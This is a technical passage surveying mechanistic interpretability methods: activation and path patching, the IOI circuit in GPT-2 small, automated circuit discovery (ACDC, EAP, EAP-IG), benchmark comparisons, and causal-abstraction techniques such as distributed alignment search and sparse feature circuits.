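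Redundancy is also a convenient explanation when a patch fails. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studied problems that a model answered differently after a harmless change of wording. Patching restored the original answer in 43 of 60 cases in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper attributes the failures to redundant pathways. But in a separate test on Qwen, intervening on MLP layers recovered 29 of the 60 cases and intervening on attention layers recovered 24, so some interventions could reach the information. To show redundancy, researchers would need to find that patching several places together works when patching each one alone does not.

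### When the methods disagree

A contrast localizer, noising, denoising and ablation can each give a different result for the same component. Each method measures something different, so comparing the results narrows down what the component does.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Localizer selects it, but no intervention has an effect | its activation differs but nothing uses the difference, or it is a backup | ablate it again after removing the known main components |
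| Localizer misses it, but noising and denoising have an effect | the localizer used a different contrast, or the change is small but consistent | score it with a paired test on the patching inputs |
| Noising has an effect, denoising doesn't | it is one of several parts that must all be right | denoise it together with other parts, or change less of the input |
| Denoising has an effect, noising doesn't | another component can do the same job | noise both components at once |
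| Zero ablation has an effect, noising and denoising don't | it handles something that both inputs share, or zero disrupts the model | use its average value, or a pair that changes more |
| Noising has a large effect, mean ablation a smaller one | the corrupted value favours the wrong answer, while the average favours neither | check whether the effect of mean ablation is about half as large |

These explanations assume a fair comparison. A localizer may average activations over all tokens while a patch changes only one position, and an effect may pass the threshold in one method but narrowly miss it in another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that changing either the corrupted input or the direction of patching can produce a different circuit for the same model and task. It is therefore best to use the same pairs, positions and measure for every method before interpreting a disagreement.

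The sign of the effect matters as well as its size. If noising a component improves the answer and denoising it makes the answer worse, the component works against the answer on these inputs. If both make the answer worse, the clean activation may not fit into the corrupted run. Patching in an activation from an unrelated input is a useful control because it shows how much a mismatched value alone worsens the answer.

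## Tracing the connections between components

Activation patching can show that a component affects the output, but not which later components use what it writes. To draw a circuit, a researcher also needs the edges between components. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose and used it to trace the IOI circuit by hand. Most later work has tried to automate the search.

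### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching measures a component's total effect, which includes both its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. Suppose component B reads the output of component A. The table gives made-up changes in the logit difference for two models.

| What the researcher patches | A acts only through B | A acts directly and B compensates |
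|---|---|---|
| A, with everything later recomputing | −2 | −0.4 |
| Only the path from A straight to the output | 0 | −2 |
| Only the path from A to B | −2 | +1.6 |

When B compensates for A, an ordinary patch makes A look unimportant, even though A contributes 2 directly. When A acts only through B, an ordinary patch measures A's full effect but doesn't show that it passes through B. Patching the paths separately distinguishes the two cases. The path effects add up to the total here, but they may not in a real model, where effects can interact.

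To measure A's effect through its connection to B, Wang and colleagues run the model four times:

1. Run the clean input and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted input and save the activations.
3. Run the clean input again with A's corrupted output, while holding every other attention head at its clean output. Record the input that B would receive.
4. Run the clean input once more with the recorded input at B. Let everything after B recompute, and measure the logit difference.

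Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks any route from A to B that passes through a third head. MLP layers still recompute, so a route through an MLP counts as direct. To measure A's direct effect on the output, the researcher treats the output as the receiver.

If B is an attention head, a researcher can separately patch the inputs to its queries, keys and values. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at each position so far, and gives more weight to positions that match more closely. It then copies a weighted mixture of the values at those positions. An earlier head can therefore affect where B attends by changing B's queries or keys, or what B copies by changing B's values.

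### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues searched backward from GPT-2 small's output. At each step, they looked for attention heads that directly affected the ones they had already found, then examined where the new heads attended. Their corrupted sentences replaced the names with three unrelated names.

The researchers first patched each head's direct path to the output at the final "to" of "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Patching three of the heads greatly lowered the logit difference. These heads attended mainly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. Patching two other heads, the negative name movers, raised the logit difference.

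Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads with a clear effect. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four heads "S-inhibition heads" because they reduce attention to the subject of the sentence. They didn't search for heads that affect the name movers' keys or values, which they judged unlikely to carry much information specific to the task.

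The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so the researchers looked for heads that affect the values there and found four. Two attend from the second "John" to the first, and the researchers called them duplicate-token heads. The other two attend to "and", the word after the first "John", which is how induction heads behave.

Induction heads normally help a model continue repeated text. If "Nathan" appears in a passage and "N" appears later, an induction head raises the logit of "athan". It depends on a previous-token head, which records the preceding token at each position. As expected, path patching into the induction heads' keys at "and" found two previous-token heads. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads' output carries information to the S-inhibition heads that "John" is a repeat and where it first occurred, rather than supplying the next word.

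Two further searches completed the circuit. Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed three more duplicate-token and induction heads, whose attention was less sharply focused. Removing the name movers and repeating the first step revealed eight backup name movers.

| Group | Heads (layer.head, counting from 0) | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | record the preceding token at each position |
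| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | detect that a name has already occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the logit of that name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over when the name movers are missing |

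Most of the 26 heads matter at only one or two positions, so the circuit contains 1.1 percent of all combinations of head and position. The circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference when everything else was set to its average on sentences with three unrelated names.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was missing anything by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If nothing was missing, the two should perform about equally well after the removal. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart in logit difference, nearly as much as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The researchers couldn't explain most of these sets. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name movers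 or the three less focused heads, matched the model's logit difference about as well as the full circuit of 26.

The circuit omits the MLP layers, which the researchers left running as normal. Removing any one MLP layer after the first made little difference, but removing all of these later layers together made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit is missing something the task requires.

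Knowing the circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake the model would make. If the model finds the recipient by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the recipient's name too should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about the gift, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on the original sentences. Mentioning John in the extra sentence instead gave an error rate of 0.4 percent, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

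In 2022, this was the most detailed account of how a language model performs a natural task, and later researchers often treated it as the correct answer when testing automatic methods for finding circuits. The circuit may not be reliable enough for that use, because it failed the hardest test in the original study, and later work has found that it changes with the wording of the prompt.

### Testing many paths at once

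Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to claims about any set of paths. They illustrate it with a network of two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, that both add to a residual stream:

output = *x* + *f*₀(*x*) + *f*₁(*x* + *f*₀(*x*))

The input *x* appears four times because it can reach the output directly, through either layer alone, or through both in turn. Suppose a researcher thinks that both layers matter but that *f*₁ doesn't use the output of *f*₀. A list of important components can't express this claim, because both layers would be on it. A list of paths can. To test it, the researcher puts a corrupted input *x*′ on the path through both layers and leaves the rest alone:

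output = *x* + *f*₀(*x*) + *f*₁(*x* + *f*₀(*x*′))

If the output hardly changes, the claim is approximately right for these inputs.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to check the standard account of induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. According to that account, an induction head's queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and its keys depend only on a previous-token head. They scored each claim on ordinary web text. A score of 100 percent means corrupting all the paths into the induction heads that the claim leaves out never changes the model's loss, and 0 percent means the claim does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant.

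The claim about values scored 64 percent, the one about keys 53 percent and the one about queries 49 percent, but all three together scored only 28 percent. The researchers then noticed that several heads in the first layer attend largely to their own position, so they pass on a transformed copy of the current token. Allowing the induction heads to read these copies raised the combined score to 49 percent. The standard account describes a real mechanism, but even after this correction it left about half of the induction heads' behavior unexplained.

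### ACDC

Tracing a circuit by hand requires a judgement at every step about which heads and inputs to examine next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced these judgements with a fixed procedure called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It starts with the complete graph and deletes edges:

1. Start at the output and consider each edge that leads into it.
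2. Replace the activation on that edge with its value from the corrupted run.
3. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from the original ones, using KL divergence.
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move to the next component back and repeat, until the search reaches the input.

The procedure is greedy, meaning it never restores a deleted edge. Each test runs with all the deleted edges still corrupted, so ACDC can delete one edge of an OR gate and then have to keep the other.

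ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge, which *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes as potentially very time-consuming. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the usual count, which treats each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs and includes edges from the embedding and to the output. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a model with ten times as many components needs about a hundred times as many passes, and each pass is slower.

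On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks. It missed the negative name movers in the IOI circuit when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only at very low thresholds. It also did poorly on two tiny models built to carry out known algorithms, but recovered both circuits perfectly when the researchers replaced activations with zero instead of corrupted values. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have no known circuit to help them choose between these settings.

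### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate passes by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. The gradient of the metric at a component's input gives, for each number in that input, how fast the metric would change if the number increased slightly. For an edge from A to B, the estimate is:

effect ≈ (A's corrupted output − A's clean output) · gradient of the metric at B's input

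The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Suppose A outputs two numbers, 2 and 1 on the clean input and 1 and 3 on the corrupted one. The changes are −1 and +2. If the gradient at B's input is 0.5 for the first number and −0.2 for the second, the estimated effect is (−1 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.2) = −0.9.

One forward pass on each input gives the outputs of every component, and one backward pass on the clean input gives every gradient. These three passes are enough to score all the edges, however many there are. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, so as not to discard components that work against the answer.

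In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand. On two of the tasks, EAP separated the edges of those circuits from other edges better than ACDC did. This is surprising because EAP's estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the true patching effects, and Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP made effects look about twice as large as they were. A rough score can still distinguish important edges from the thousands that do almost nothing. The best results on this task came from using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

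### When the gradient misleads

A gradient describes only how the metric changes near the clean activation. Suppose that the metric is min(*z*, 1), which equals *z* up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and that patching an edge lowers *z* from 3 to 0.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of the patch | min(0, 1) − min(3, 1) | −1 |
| Gradient at the clean value | (0 − 3) × 0 | 0 |
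| Average gradient between 3 and 0 | (0 − 3) × 1/3 | −1 |

At *z* = 3 the metric is flat, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge no importance. Between 3 and 0, the gradient is 0 for two thirds of the way and 1 for the rest. Multiplying its average, 1/3, by the change in *z* gives the correct drop of 1 in the metric. EAP can also overestimate an effect. If a patch raises *z* from 0.5 to 3, the gradient at 0.5 predicts an increase of 2.5, but the metric rises by only 0.5.

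Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used this idea to improve EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, is named after integrated gradients, an earlier technique for averaging gradients between two inputs. EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. It typically uses five blends, so in theory it needs about five times as much computation as EAP.

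Averaging over so few points gives only an approximate estimate. In the example above, only one of five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) would have a gradient of 1, so the estimate would be −0.6. Blending the prompts also changes every activation in the model together, while a real patch changes only one edge. EAP-IG's estimate can therefore differ from the true effect even with many more points. A variant blends the activations themselves, but it needs more computation as the number of layers grows.

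Blending also lets researchers use KL divergence, which they can't do with EAP. Before any patch, the model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and EAP would score every edge at zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits preserved the model's performance at least as well as EAP's on every task. The gap was widest for subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. Without that edge, many heads in the circuit had no input from the prompt.

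Neither EAP nor EAP-IG did well on the IOI task. Their circuits levelled off at about 60 percent of the logit difference, while circuits built from true patching effects soon preserved more than 80 percent. The gradient methods may therefore be least dependable on the task that researchers have studied most, although later benchmark results for IOI are better.

### Learning which edges to keep

Another approach trains a mask that gives each edge a number between 0 and 1. At 1, the edge carries its clean activation, and at 0 it carries the corrupted one. Training adjusts only the mask, not the model's weights, to keep the model's predictions close to the original, with a penalty for each edge retained. Rounding the numbers to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit. Because all the numbers change together, training can take account of edges that matter only in combination, which methods that score each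 edge separately can't do. But it needs a lot of memory, and the size of the circuit depends on the strength of the penalty. Training can also appear to find a circuit where none was learned. When Conmy and colleagues applied a mask over components to a network whose learned weights they had reset, it still reproduced some of the network's outputs.

### How the methods rank

*MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares these methods on the same models and tasks. The researchers build circuits of ten sizes for each method, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and measure faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that each circuit preserves. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score. The last column in the table below averages the published scores over all 11 combinations of model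 and task.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
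| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | too costly |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | too costly |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended inputs first overall, but its lead over plain EAP is small. Using corrupted activations made a much bigger difference than averaging gradients. EAP scored 0.08 with activations from matched inputs and 0.19 with dataset averages. The comparison favours matched inputs somewhat, because the benchmark also uses them to test the circuits. Information flow routes link components whose outputs and inputs are similar, without using matched inputs or interventions. They did better than chance but much worse than EAP.

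Patching every edge did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that EAP only approximates the same calculation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is so slow. They also point out that patching tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges together. But EAP has the same limitation, so the number of examples may be the more important reason.

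The distance also depends little on small circuits, because it gives equal weight to equal ranges of size. Circuits with more than half of the model's edges determine half of the score, and those with less than 1 percent determine only about 1 percent. Researchers usually want a circuit small enough to understand, and two methods with nearly equal scores could differ considerably at that size.

In November 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight methods for finding circuits that three teams entered. The table gives results on a second measure, the circuit performance ratio, which is the average share of the logit difference that circuits preserve. A higher ratio is better, and it can exceed 1 if circuits leave out components that work against the answer.

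| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs (existing method) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Patching every edge (existing method) | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Combined scores from four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Filtering out inconsistent edges | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Scoring whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Mondorf and colleagues got the highest ratios by averaging the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. They started the mask's training from EAP-IG's scores to shorten it. They submitted results only for the two smallest models, so it isn't clear whether the gain would hold in larger ones.

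Nikankin and colleagues noticed that EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on some examples and a negative one on others. They recalculated the scores on many random samples of the data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. Their circuits came closest to the full model on IOI, with distances of 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen. Existing methods had already reached 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 to 0.02 in Qwen, so there was little room to improve. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, their distance was 0.45, much worse than EAP's 0.09.

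Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, scored complete paths from the input to the output. Patching the edge from A to B changes B's output, and that change spreads along every route from B. Their method follows the change along a single route and blocks the others. A model has too many paths to test them all, so the search works back from the output and extends only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. The method did well in GPT-2 small but failed in Qwen, which has twice as many layers. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges in the larger model.

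### Edges at particular positions

Most automatic methods treat an edge as either in the circuit at every token position or not in it at all. The IOI circuit shows why this is a problem: the duplicate-token heads matter at the second "John", and the name movers matter at the final "to". Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors that can result from adding up an edge's scores over all positions:

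- An edge that scores +10 at one position and −10 at another gets a total of 0, so the method may discard it.
- An edge that scores 1 at each of 15 positions gets a total of 15 and outranks an edge that scores 10 at the only position where it matters.

To see how often scores cancel, the researchers ranked GPT-2 small's edges on IOI twice, once adding up the signed scores across positions and once ignoring the signs. Of the top 1 percent of edges, 17 percent differed between the two rankings. Repeating the same ranking on different samples of the data changed only 4 percent of the top edges.

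Their version of EAP scores each edge separately at each position, and also scores the connections that attention makes between positions. To score one of these connections, it replaces a single query, key or value with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits matched the model's answers about as often as ordinary circuits did, but had orders of magnitude fewer edges when each edge was counted once for every position where it appears.

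Scores for a position are only comparable across prompts if that position plays the same role in each. Haklay and colleagues handle prompts of different lengths by dividing them into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the spans and label the prompts. When they also told it which tokens most affected the model's answer, the circuits were about as good as those based on spans people chose. But the spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so the method suits variations on a template better than free text.

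### Narrowing the search before patching

Path patching is still too slow to apply to every head of a large model. In November 2025, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, proposed Accelerated Path Patching, which first discards heads that are unlikely to matter. It adapts a method for shrinking models that scores each head by the size of its weights and activations. The new version replaces the activations with the difference between clean and corrupted activations:

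score = size of the weight × size of (clean activation − corrupted activation)

Like a contrast localizer, this filter doesn't test whether the output depends on the heads it selects. Used alone, it gave circuits that were too large, though it was more selective than the original filter. When Andersen and colleagues made each filter's circuits perform as well as those from path patching in GPT-2 small, both filters kept about 86 percent of the heads that path patching had found. But the original filter had to keep 55 percent of the model's heads, compared with 32 percent for the contrastive one.

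Some heads are necessary but behave the same way on both inputs, so the contrastive filter misses them. Andersen and colleagues therefore keep any head that passes either filter, and run path patching only on those. They report that this cuts the number of heads to search by 56 percent on average. But the sizes they list for four models and five tasks suggest that the average cut is about 65 percent and the smallest is 56 percent. Path patching then took 60 to 93 percent less time.

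The circuits found with filters preserved 70 percent of the models' logit difference on average, compared with 76 percent for path patching without a filter. Most of the loss came from a few cases. For the gendered pronoun task in GPT-2 small, both methods found circuits of five heads that preserved about 75 percent. For IOI in GPT-2 large, the filters discarded nearly half of the heads that full path patching had found, and the share preserved fell from 93 to 68 percent. Later patching cannot recover a head that a filter has removed.

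## Working out what information a component carries

Tracing a circuit shows which components exchange information, but not what the information is. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", the repeated name. They could do this by passing on either the name itself or its position, and in any single sentence the two would have the same effect. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a pair of inputs for which the two interpretations predict different outputs.

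### Pairs that separate two interpretations

Suppose a researcher runs the model on "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and patches one head with its activation from "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The prompt that receives the activation is the base, and the one that supplies it is the source. The correct next word is "Mary" in both, but John, the repeated name, comes first in the base and second in the source.

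- If the head carries "avoid the name John", its message is the same in both sentences, so the answer stays "Mary".
- If the head carries "avoid the second name", the patch steers the model away from "Mary", which is the second name in the base, and the answer becomes "John".

Other sources separate the two interpretations less well, or not at all. The table gives the answer each interpretation predicts for the same base.

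| Names in the source | Head carries the name | Head carries the position |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Mary | John |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | John |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Mary |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | no preference | Mary |

The second source can help to find the head, but it can't show which interpretation is right.

These predictions assume that the patched head alone determines the answer. If several heads contribute to it, patching one may only reduce the logit difference.

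### Name and position in the S-inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues ran this test on all four S-inhibition heads together. Their sources either kept or inverted the position of the repeated name, and either kept its identity, inverted it or replaced it with a random name. The table shows the logit difference after each patch.

| | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
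| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The example above corresponds to the top right cell. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John" on average. If the heads carried only the name, this patch would have changed nothing. If they carried only the position, the three rows would be the same. A simple sum comes within 0.5 of every value in the table:

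logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original, −1 for the inverted version, and 0 for a random name. The heads carry both kinds of information, but position has more than twice as much effect.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the origin of the position signal. They patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with activations from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. This lowered the logit difference at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name without moving it had less than 8 percent of that effect. The name must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads by another route, perhaps directly from the second "John", which they attend to.

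"Position" could mean several things. When the researchers patched from sentences with longer openings, which moved both occurrences of "John" equally, the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after), so the signal doesn't depend on absolute position. Wang and colleagues expect that it mostly encodes the distance between the two occurrences, but a signal for "first name" or "second name" would also fit this result. Adding words between the names and the second "John" could distinguish the two interpretations, because it changes the distance but not the order.

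### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of test into a general method. The researcher writes a small causal model, an algorithm with named intermediate variables, and matches each variable to a place in the network. The researcher then swaps a variable's value between two inputs in the causal model, patches the matching place in the network, and compares the outputs. This use of activation patching is called an interchange intervention. If the outputs agree for every pair of inputs and every variable, the causal model is an abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way.

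One example is a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm first adds *x* and *y*, then adds *z*. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), replacing the intermediate sum 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 gives 9 + 3 = 12. If patching the place proposed to hold this sum also makes the network output 12, the result supports the hypothesis.

This pair alone is weak evidence, however, because every number in the source is 3 larger than in the base, so a place that carries *y* + *z* or *x* + *z* would also give 12. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, *x* + *y* predicts 13, *y* + *z* predicts 16 and *x* + *z* predicts 15. Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring agreement on all pairs, but a researcher who can test only a sample needs to choose pairs for which the hypotheses predict different outputs.

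Real networks rarely match a causal model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. A high score doesn't show that the component carries only the variable being tested. For example, a causal model with only a position variable would correctly predict the average preference for "John" in the top right cell of the IOI table, even though the heads also carry the name.

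### Learning a direction to swap

Patching a whole head swaps all the information it carries. Well-chosen input pairs can hold some of that information fixed, but they don't show which part of the activation represents the name and which represents the position. Patching single units may not help either, because a variable can be spread across several of them.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that decides whether two inputs, *p* and *q*, are both true. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and a positive output means "true":

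*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8

In the base input, *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, and in the source input both are 1. Copying *p* from the source should make the output true. But copying *h*₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false, because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees and so *h*₁ mixes *p* and *q*. Rotating the hidden activations back gives two coordinates equal to *p* and *q*. Copying the first of these from the source gives 0.08, which is true.

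Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns such a rotation:

1. Rotate the base and source activations in the same way.
2. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network continue.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the output matches the causal model's prediction as often as possible.

Swapping a single coordinate amounts to patching along one direction, *v*, of length 1:

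patched activation = base activation + (source's amount along *v* − base's amount along *v*) × *v*

The network's own weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale*, a 2023 extension of the method, also learns how many coordinates to swap.

An interpretation can reach 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy even when a more detailed one fits equally well. Geiger and colleagues reached that score on two tasks. In the first, a network judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Using DAS, the researchers found a variable for whether each pair matched, but couldn't break it down into representations of the individual objects. In the second, a language model judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The variable that seemed to represent entailment turned out to consist of two separate representations,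 one for each word.

### Patching learned features

DAS requires the researcher to propose a variable first. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead start with features that sparse autoencoders have learned, and work out what they mean afterwards. An autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum:

activation = a few active features + a constant + an error term

The features and error terms become the nodes of the circuit. Marks and colleagues use averaged gradients to estimate the effect of patching each node, and keep the nodes with large effects. They label the features by examining the text that activates them and the outputs they promote.

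They tested the method on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using pairs that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of single units needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison favours features because each error term counts as only one node but can contain a lot of unexplained information. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. They also measured performance only from layer 2 onward, since the earliest layers mostly handle specific words.

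A smaller circuit of 86 nodes kept the labelling manageable. It was examined on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detected whether the main subject was singular or plural. Others detected the clause after the subject and helped carry this information to the end of that clause, where further features promoted the matching verb form. This account is readable, but the 86 nodes reproduced only 21 percent of the model's performance.

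A second experiment tested whether the labels were useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then removed the features a person had judged irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, and the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent. The labels were accurate enough to predict the effect of removing the features.

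Researchers still disagree about whether learned features are necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can be small too. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single number in a component's output or the residual stream, so their comparison may be weak evidence about the hidden units inside MLP layers.

### Results from the shared task

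The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which Arad and colleagues describe, also had a track for locating causal variables. Hirlimann and colleagues entered two methods that add non-linear functions to DAS. The simpler one passes the rotated activations through tanh, which compresses large values, and the other also uses a small MLP during training.

The gains were clearest on questions about cities, where the task was to change one fact the model gives about a city, such as its continent, without changing others. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

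| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 53% | 47% | 47% |
| Selected single units | 68% | 53% | 58% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64% | 50% | 55% |
| Directions from DAS | 75% | 58% | 63% |
| DAS with tanh | 84% | 70% | 72% |
| DAS with an MLP | 83% | 70% | 72% |

Swapping the whole activation did worst, as expected if one activation carries several facts about the city. Autoencoder features did slightly worse than single units, so features that are easier to interpret aren't necessarily better for isolating a chosen variable.

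The new methods made little difference on other tasks. For the carried digit in addition, DAS with tanh scored 53 percent, and plain DAS scored 54 percent. On multiple-choice questions in the same model, adding the MLP raised the score for the position of the right answer from 77 to 81 percent. The team submitted no results for IOI.

A more flexible method can also find a variable that the model doesn't use. Arad and colleagues cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) for the warning that non-linear methods may be able to locate almost any feature, including ones absent from the model. The higher scores therefore need further checks before they count as evidence of a better explanation.

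### Directions that activate a dormant pathway

Even a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching along a direction can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They construct a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

| Hidden unit | Value | Weight in the output | Role |
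|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | *x* | 0 | varies with the input but is disconnected from the output |
| *h*₂ | 0 | 2 | could affect the output but is dormant |
| *h*₃ | *x* | 1 | carries the input to the output |

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the base's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the source's are (5, 0, 5). Patching *h*₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally spreads the difference of 4 in *h*₁ over both units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as from patching *h*₃, which carries *x* to the output. But this second patch changes the output by using the variation in a disconnected unit, *h*₁, to switch on a dormant one, *h*₂.

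Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used DAS to find a direction for the repeated name's position in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Both locations lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but earlier work had found no significant role for this MLP. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference, as a percentage of its original value. A drop of more than 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

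| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the connected part of the direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

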